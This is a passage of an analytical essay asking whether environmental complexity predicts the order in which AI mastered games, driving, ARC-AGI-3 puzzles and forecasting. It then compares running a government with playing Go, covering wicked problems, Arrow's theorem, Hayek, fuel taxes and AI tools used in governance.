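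AI also mastered some games with chance or hidden information before games with neither. Gerald Tesauro's program reached expert level at backgammon, which involves chance, in 1992, five years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. In January 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes, more than a year before AlphaGo beat Lee at Go. That version of poker has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. The version without a betting limit has about $10^{161}$, and AI mastered it less than a year after Go. In these cases, the size of the game predicts the date of mastery better than the presence of chance or hidden information does.

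The quiz show *Jeopardy!* is a stranger case. Its clues use wordplay and can be about almost anything, yet IBM's Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011, five years before AlphaGo's victory. Watson didn't have to plan far ahead, and people had already written down most of the answers.

### Other reasons for the order

The dates also depend on computing power and effort. Just before the Lee match, Miles Brundage noted in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that 15 to 20 people had worked on AlphaGo and that its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. More hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player rated 800 points higher than an opponent should score about 99%. Brundage thought that the same algorithms probably couldn't have produced a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier.

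This is compatible with the idea that complexity sets the order, since a larger game may need faster computers. A more serious problem is that researchers choose which games to work on, and they tend to look for a slightly harder one once a program has beaten the champion. DeepMind and the makers of StarCraft II released tools for research on that game in August 2017, after AlphaGo had won at Go. If researchers choose tasks partly by difficulty, the order in which they succeed is weak evidence that difficulty determined that order.

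The sequence is even weaker evidence about general capability, because every program in the table was narrow. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) recalls Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 argument that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Programs instead won by searching a tree of moves and replies. Roitblat argues that people do most of the work in such successes by giving the problem definite states, moves and goals. Brundage similarly described the progress up to 2016 as progress in general methods for building narrow systems.

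### Driverless taxis

Taxi driving has almost every property that Russell and Norvig consider hard, so if AI mastered tasks in order of complexity, it should come late. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, a year after AlphaStar's success and two years before Cicero's. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas.

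Whether this counts as mastery depends on the standard. Waymo's cars carry passengers only in areas the company has prepared for, and they can send requests for advice to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic while they waited for staff to confirm what to do. A human driver would usually have treated the junction as a four-way stop and carried on.

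Driving took more than a decade of work, while AlphaZero mastered three board games within 24 hours of training. Part of the difference is the feedback available during training. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots, told Quanta Magazine that the successes in games had all come in settings a computer can simulate perfectly. A driving simulator may leave out bad weather, an unpredictable cyclist or a bird flying straight at the camera.

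Real roads supply these surprises, but slowly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US death rate at the time was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in $m$ miles would be

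$$e^{-1.09\,m/100{,}000{,}000}.$$

This falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Engineers can learn from near misses and minor crashes much sooner, but a Go program gets a definite result after every game.

Waymo's system is also narrow. It can drive, but it can't mark an essay or run a hotel. Its environment has nearly all the difficult properties, yet driving there has not required general capability, at least when the company limits where the cars go and people help in unusual situations.

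### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could more easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years evolving better perception and movement, so we do these things without noticing how much work they involve, whereas chess is recent and we have to think about every move.

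People usually mean "hard for humans" when they call a task hard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses Magnus Carlsen as an example. He is perhaps the best chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. The paper concludes that he isn't objectively good at chess, though computers aren't obviously a more objective standard than people.

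Moravec's paradox is a much bigger problem for ranking tasks by how clever a person has to be to do them than for ranking them by the complexity of their environments. A toddler crossing a messy room deals with continuous movement, hidden objects and perhaps a dog, while a chess player deals with 64 squares and fixed rules. By Russell and Norvig's properties, the room is the more complex environment, so we should expect AI to master chess first.

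Robots have recently become much more capable. In 2018, Finn gave screwing on a bottle cap as an example of a task for which robots needed real-world experience. In November 2026, Anthropic published a video of robots controlled by its model Claude Fable 5.2, one of which unscrewed a bottle cap. According to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model was also much better than earlier ones at robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

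Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Many factories would find one failure in every 25 attempts too many. The paradox has weakened but hasn't disappeared. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Few people could do that, but many could probably learn to sort the parts in a morning.

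### Unfamiliar games with no people in them

Language models are a clearer exception to the order that complexity predicts. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could talk with strangers about almost any subject. More than three years later, much better models still failed at simple games they hadn't seen before.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no people, words or numbers, and nothing changes until the player acts. Some have guards or other objects that behave like simple agents. Otherwise, the main difficulties on Russell and Norvig's list are that the rules are unknown and that each move affects what the player can do later.

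The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve every game, while the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Here, "can solve" means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it, so a typical person might well fail some games.

The model's score isn't the percentage of games it won, because the test also rewards efficiency. If a typical successful player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

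$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first as efficiently as a person earns one fifteenth of the marks, or 6.7%. A model could score about 0.5% by doing this in four of the 55 games and completing nothing in the others.

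Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT‑5.5. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company was surprised that GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, did badly at the games. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories tripled its score. With these settings, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

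In September, GPT‑6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With another harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing memory, Astra scored 99.9%. With a slightly different setting of the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

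Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score depended on a special set-up. But the rules of the games were equally complex with both set-ups, and Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory tools even at the lowest reasoning setting. Much of its earlier trouble with the standard harness therefore seems to have come from losing track of what it had worked out.

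Scores on these games have little room left to rise. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of picture puzzles, in a competition for systems that run without internet access. The best entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in the results that OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reported in December.

### What human text supplies

The most obvious reason conversation came first is that people have written so much. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to take in that many. The text includes arguments, apologies, jokes, negotiations and advice columns, so a model can learn a great deal about people from it, but there is no such record for an unfamiliar game.

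The content of training text may also help explain Moravec's paradox. People write a lot about chess openings but hardly anything about how they keep their balance on a bus, because most couldn't describe it. A model trained on text can therefore learn much more about chess than about balance.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper makes the stronger claim that today's reasoning models can automate work only where their training covers the subject well and their answers can be checked exactly. This fits their success at programming, where a computer can run the code and test it. The paper adds that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. That seems too strong, since most people also reason better about things they know.

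Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this explanation, because the games in the test were private and human text contained nothing about them. Astra may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules. OpenAI may also have trained it on many similar games, whether or not it meant to prepare for this test. The Foundation suspects something like this happened with its older puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' number codes for colours even though its instructions didn't mention them. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The Foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones to make such training less useful. The published scores don't show how much each factor contributed to Astra's results.

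People can also make up for missing data with special engineering. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers supplied some of the knowledge needed for the first game, much as experts supplied some of Deep Blue's knowledge of chess.

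### Uneven ability and unequal standards

A general system can fail at a simple task because it lacks one thing the task requires. A receptionist who handles every kind of guest well may be unable to solve a child's sliding puzzle, but this doesn't show that the puzzle requires broader ability than the job. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 showed only that models lacked something its games required, not that the games required broader ability than conversation.

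The comparison also holds games to a stricter standard than conversation. Many different replies can keep a conversation going, and people forgive a vague or slightly wrong one. A player finishes a game level only by meeting its exact goal, and loses points for wasted moves. When conversation has an equally strict goal, such as getting a patient to choose the right level of care, models have done much worse than their fluency suggested. Models reached a moderate standard in conversation, the more complex environment, before they reached a high standard in games, which isn't the same as mastering the more complex environment first.

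Even the newest models have uneven abilities. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI) but finds that it falls well behind people in some important areas. His definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and deliberately leaves out the physical world and dealing with other people, so a system could meet it without being able to do most jobs.

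### What complexity predicts

Complexity roughly predicts the order in which AI mastered tasks with similar data and feedback. Board games are the best example, because a computer can simulate them quickly and the rules determine who won. The larger games generally took longer to master. Complexity alone is a poor guide when the tasks have little else in common.

Predicting how proteins fold and planning cancer treatment are both very complex problems, but only protein folding had many known answers and a quick way to check predictions. When Quanta Magazine published its article in 2018, researchers hoped that AI would soon help with protein folding, and IBM was struggling to make Watson useful for planning cancer treatment. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures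 that scientists had already worked out, and DeepMind could check each prediction against a measured structure. The results of a cancer treatment, however, may take years to appear, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done with another treatment.

Slow feedback can also delay mastery of a very simple task. Suppose a forester wants to know which of three fertilisers will make a new variety of oak tallest after 50 years. There are only three choices and no people to persuade. If nothing measured earlier predicts the final height, no system can learn the answer from experience in less than 50 years, however intelligent it is.

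The record therefore supports an explanation that combines complexity with the supply of data and the speed of feedback, with some allowance for computing power and effort. This explanation is easier to fit to past cases than to test, because nobody has measured all these factors on a common scale. In 2018, someone who knew only the complexity of each task would have had little reason to expect AI to converse fluently before it succeeded at small puzzle games. Someone who also knew how much text was available might have predicted better, but would still have had to guess that a program could learn to talk by predicting words.

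## Running a government compared with playing Go

A government operates in a very complex environment, without the quick, clear feedback that helped AI master Go. In the table below, "government" means a national cabinet and its ministries, which raise and spend money, make laws and deal with other countries. The first seven rows are Russell and Norvig's properties. The remaining rows cover the time horizon, the range of objects and actions, the measure of success and the chance to practise.

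| Property | Playing Go | Running a government |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | The whole board | Samples and estimates, often months old |
| Other agents | One opponent with opposite aims | Millions of people, firms and other governments with mixed aims |
| Chance | None | Droughts, epidemics, bank failures |
| Effect on later decisions | Until the end of the game | Often long after the government has left office |
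| Change while deciding | Only the clock | Constant |
| Quantities | Discrete | Mostly continuous, such as prices and tax rates |
| Rules | Complete and fixed | Laws are written down, but people's reactions are mostly unknown |
| Horizon | A few hundred moves | Decades |
| Kinds of object | Stones and points | No limit |
| Possible actions | About $10^2$ a turn | Nobody can list them |
| Measure of success | The score at the end | Disputed |
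| Practice | Millions of complete games | A few terms of office |

AI systems can already handle some of the difficulties in the right-hand column. Poker programs deal with chance and hidden cards, and driverless cars with continuous quantities and constant change. Examples of AI mastering the difficulties in the last two rows are harder to find.

### Disputed aims

Suppose a government cuts unemployment by two percentage points while rents rise by a fifth. Someone who has found a job and someone who can no longer afford their flat may disagree about whether the government has done well, even if they accept the same figures.

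In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called such problems *wicked*, meaning stubborn rather than evil. They called the opposite kind *tame*, and one of their examples was a chess player trying to force checkmate in five moves. The player knows the goal and can tell when they have reached it.

"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten features of wicked problems. One is that the way people explain the problem determines which solutions they consider. If planners blame street crime on a shortage of police, they will consider hiring more, but if they blame a lack of jobs, they will look for ways to create them. Wicked problems also have no point at which they are solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. And every attempt has lasting effects. A city can't build a motorway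 as a trial, because it would have to demolish the houses in its path first.

The label "wicked" can be misleading if it suggests that there are only two kinds of problem. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that policy problems differ by degree and that wicked problems aren't a separate class. Much of what governments do is fairly tame, such as paying a pension on the right day, where everyone agrees on what the task means.

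Asking the citizens doesn't settle the aims either. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He wanted a method that works whatever rankings people hold and meets three conditions:

- If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
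- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no method can do all of this. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another, as it did for the three colleagues choosing a restaurant. One way around this is to also ask how strongly people feel about their preferences, but then somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

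People who disagree about aims can often still agree on what to do, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). One member of parliament may vote for a new railway to reduce pollution and another to help a town in their district. Lindblom thought that officials mostly compare a few small changes to existing policy and correct their mistakes later. That requires much less knowledge than choosing the best of all possible policies, though it works badly when a small change isn't enough.

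### One history and no reruns

AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Britain held 22 general elections between 1945 and 2024, and the country had changed each time a new government took office.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman attribute AlphaZero's success partly to its ability to return to the same position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world. They add that when any step can lead to a dead end, learning from a distant reward becomes much harder as the number of steps grows. For example, if each step has a 5% chance of ruining the plan, an agent that acts at random gets through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. It would learn almost nothing from the other attempts except that they failed.

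A government also has trouble learning from its successes. If unemployment falls after a tax cut, the cause may be the tax cut, a boom abroad or something the previous government did. A Go program can't be sure which move won a game either, but it can test a move by playing from the same position another thousand times.

Governments can sometimes come close to rerunning a decision. In 1998, Mexico began paying poor families in 320 randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school, while families in 186 similar villages got no payments until about the end of 1999. Enrolment rose more in the villages that were paid first, which was good evidence that the payments worked. The government couldn't have tested a new currency or a peace treaty in the same way.

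### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

A Go player can see the whole position on the board, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge that matters to an economy is scattered among the people in it. He was writing against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it wouldn't know which machine is standing idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty.

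Sending reports to the capital doesn't solve this, because statistics group together things that differ in quality or location, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions should be left to people who know the local circumstances. These people still need some information about the rest of the economy, which they can get from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know that the mine has closed.

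A country is much harder to observe than a Go board, but a government doesn't need to observe all of it. For example, a government that leaves the supply of tin to the market doesn't have to know where the tin is.

Officials today could collect far more of this knowledge than a planning board could in 1945, because data on card payments and phone locations are available almost immediately. But some of it doesn't exist until a person has to choose. A commuter may not know whether she would give up her car if petrol cost €2 a litre until it reaches that price.

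Prices also leave out some effects of a purchase. The usual economic argument for taxing fuel is that a driver who buys petrol pays for the oil, the refining and the delivery, but not for the harm the exhaust does to other people.

### What a fuel tax involves

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide. If a government values the damage at €100 a tonne, the tax should be 23 cents a litre. To choose the €100 figure, it needs estimates of how much warming another tonne causes and what that warming will cost. It also has to make a value judgement about how much a loss to somebody in 2100 counts today.

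Next, it has to predict what drivers will do. Suppose petrol costs €1.50 a litre, the country's 20 million households buy 10 billion litres a year, and every 1% rise in price reduces sales by 0.25%. The tax raises the price by about 15%, so sales fall by nearly 4%. In the first year, the tax brings in about €2.2 billion and cuts carbon dioxide emissions by almost 900,000 tonnes. If the government shares the money equally, each household gets about €111. A household without a car keeps all of it, while a rural household that used to buy 1,500 litres a year cuts back a little, pays about €332 in tax and ends up €221 worse off.

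The tax must also be lawful. In December 2009, France's Constitutional Council struck down a carbon tax because the tax exempted too many large polluters. Drivers who live near a border can fill up in the next country, and if farmers pay a lower rate, somebody has to stop them from selling their diesel to the neighbours.

Most of the remaining work is with people. Ministers have to explain the tax to the public and bargain with hauliers, farmers and members of their own party, who each have a reason to exaggerate how much it would hurt. France planned to raise its fuel taxes in January 2019, by about 6.5 cents a litre for diesel and 3 cents for petrol. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people in yellow vests blocked roads and roundabouts in protest. The government dropped the increase less than three weeks later.

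Returning the revenue to the public might not have saved France's planned carbon tax increase. After the Yellow Vest protests, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be shared equally among all adults. Most rejected it and overestimated how much they would lose, and those who opposed the tax tended to dismiss information in its favour. A government can therefore fail to win support for an economically sound policy because people don't believe what it tells them.

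A single climate policy draws on climate science, economics, law, administration, negotiation and persuasion. These abilities are quite different from each other, and a policy on hospitals or defence would require a different set. This is good evidence that governing requires broader capability than Go, where every decision is about the same stones on the same board.

### Whether one agent needs all of it

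No single person does all of this work. A finance ministry has economists who have never drafted a law and lawyers who may not know how a refinery works. The organisation as a whole needs broad capability, but most of its members can be specialists.

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that government has already become too complex for the human mind and needs artificial general intelligence. One of his examples is the 4,334-page US tariff schedule for 2022. But nobody has to hold the whole schedule in mind, because a customs officer inspecting a crate of umbrellas only has to find the line for umbrellas.

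Tariffs are easy to divide in this way because the duty on umbrellas usually has little to do with the duty on cheese. But Grisogono warns that in many complex problems, handling the parts separately creates new problems where they interact. The French fuel tax is an example. The government had replaced most of its wealth tax in January 2018 and lowered the speed limit on many country roads in July. Different officials could defend each measure, but a rural driver faced a lower speed limit and a higher fuel bill in the same year that the rich got a tax cut.

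Somebody therefore has to consider the measures together. That person needs to know a little about many subjects and when to call an expert. This is a kind of general capability, though it is less demanding than mastering every subject. The comparison with Go shows that a government needs broad capability in total, but not that one person or AI system must have all of it.

### Governing at all and governing well

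The comparison is also unfair because it usually sets superhuman play at Go against merely being able to run a country. Programs could beat complete beginners at Go by around 1970, decades before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Countries can get by with very little government, at least for a while. After its election in June 2010, Belgium took 541 days to form a new government. The old ministers stayed on as caretakers, civil servants kept paying pensions, and Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union for half of 2010. The US Congress often funds the government for a few months by continuing the previous year's spending. By Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty, a task is easy if a short policy does well enough, and "do the same as last year" is a very short policy.

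Following an old policy stops working when the world changes or the policy was wrong to begin with. Atreides gives the example of the Colorado River. Since 1922, US states have divided up 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, although the average flow is well below that. They have kept using that figure while groundwater has run down and land has sunk.

Low standards therefore explain why people of ordinary ability can govern. Governing well may still be much harder than playing Go at a superhuman level, but without an agreed score nobody can say how much harder, or how close the best governments have come to doing it.

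### Whether more intelligence would help

Even a government that wanted to do much better might gain little from being more intelligent, because, Barak and Edelman argue, the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. A good weather model easily beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but neither beats the seasonal average for a day next month. Barak and Edelman expect long-term strategy to be similar, so they think an AI engineer would have a large advantage over a human one, but an AI chief executive would have little or none.

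They support this with test scores from the Swedish army, where the average man scores about 5. Mayors averaged 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4, compared with 7.0 for economists and 7.4 for doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The scores are weak evidence for this. They show whom parties and voters choose, and voters may care more about whether a candidate seems honest or shares their views, so a town might not elect a cleverer mayor even if she would run it better. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it were worthwhile. This argument is weaker for parliaments, which don't recruit in a market. Like the modest correlation between intelligence and leadership, the scores also compare people only with other people, so they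 are little evidence about a system that differs from all of them.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines beat people so easily at chess because speed matters there, and that it matters in few other tasks. They add that in many areas chance makes some error unavoidable, and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

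Research on forecasting gives this view some support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted events about five years away, roughly one term of office.

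Predicting individual lives is also hard. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American 15-year-olds and their families were doing. They had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected since the children were born (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The best predictions of school grades reduced the squared error by only about 20% compared with guessing the average for everyone. For evictions and parents losing their jobs, the reduction was about 5%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries, many of which used machine learning.

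Some studies that seemed to show large gains from machine learning in social prediction contained mistakes. According to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor and Narayanan found that in several studies on predicting civil wars, information from the test data had leaked into the training data. Once they corrected this, the complicated models did no better than much older statistical methods.

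### Forecasters who do better

The fact that prediction has limits doesn't mean people have reached them. Sotala makes this objection in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, citing research by James Shanteau on which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters do, because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts, parole officers and people who select staff generally don't develop it. Much government work is more like theirs, so experts in government may be far from the limit because they have had little useful feedback.

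Tetlock's later work also showed that some people are much better at forecasting than others. He and Barbara Mellers ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and called the top 2% *superforecasters*. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups were forecasting the same chaotic world, so skill accounted for the fivefold difference, though even the superforecasters' 300 days is less than a year.

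AI has now caught up with very good forecasters. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, had spent less than 150 hours on it. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that they forecast only four months ahead.

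In a stricter comparison, however, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, which could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That seems premature for forecasting. AI drawing level with professional forecasters could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can know, or that AI is about to overtake them. If AI systems pull well ahead over the next few years, the prediction will have failed.

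Part of the improvement in forecasting comes from practice that governments can't have. Developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, see what it predicts, change the instructions and try again. This works because the forecast doesn't affect what happened. A minister who wants to know whether a smaller increase in fuel tax would have avoided the French protests can't look up the answer, because the government announced the larger one.

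Working out how to use forecasts may also be harder than making them accurate, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. A minister who learns that a planned tax has a 70% chance of causing protests must still decide whether to lower it, delay it or go ahead. But a government can do well without accurate forecasts. Nobody can say in which year the next pandemic will start, but a country with spare hospital beds and a stock of masks will cope better when it does. Intelligence could help a government make such preparations and respond faster, even if it didn't make the government's predictions more accurate.

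### AI in parts of governing

Researchers have tried AI on several parts of governing, usually after removing much of what makes governing hard. One of the best-known attempts is the AI Economist, which a Salesforce team (Zheng, Trott and colleagues) described in 2020. In a small simulated economy, workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planning program set income tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The workers learned to dodge tax by moving income from one period to another, so the planner had to deal with at least a simple version of how people react to taxes.

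The researchers measured success by multiplying a score for equality by a score for output. The planner did 16% better on this measure than a well-known tax formula from economics. But the researchers had chosen the measure, so there was no dispute about aims. The planner could also restart the economy as often as it needed, and the workers could not vote, strike or leave the country.

Google DeepMind's "Democratic AI" let people judge how an AI system divided money (Koster and colleagues, 2022). Four players received unequal amounts and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the system divided it among them. The system had learned to propose divisions that people would vote for by training with simulated players based on data from real ones. Real players then tried its method and a rival one, and a majority preferred the AI's. That method took account of how much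 each player had started with and gave little to those who contributed almost nothing.

Using a vote instead of a measure chosen by the researchers brought the game closer to real politics. But the players had only one thing to decide, every contribution was visible, and a game lasted ten rounds. They couldn't campaign or form alliances. Koster and colleagues described their work as a way to design and study such methods, not as a plan for putting AI in charge of public decisions.

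The Habermas Machine, also from Google DeepMind, helps people who disagree find common ground (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts statements that the group might support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the most promising draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting method, which must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. The statements weren't binding, so participants didn't have to bear the consequences of what they agreed to and had little reason to lie about their views.

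Governments have mostly used AI for narrower jobs. In 2025, the UK government announced that a tool called Consult had sorted by theme more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Its results were close to those of human officials. Officials still had to decide what to do about the responses.

Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. The government did not explain at the time how people would oversee it, but a presidential decree made Rama responsible for it, so a person still answered for its decisions. Choosing the best bid is also only one step in a tender. If a company bribes an official to write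 requirements that favor it, a program that scores every bid correctly will still choose that company.
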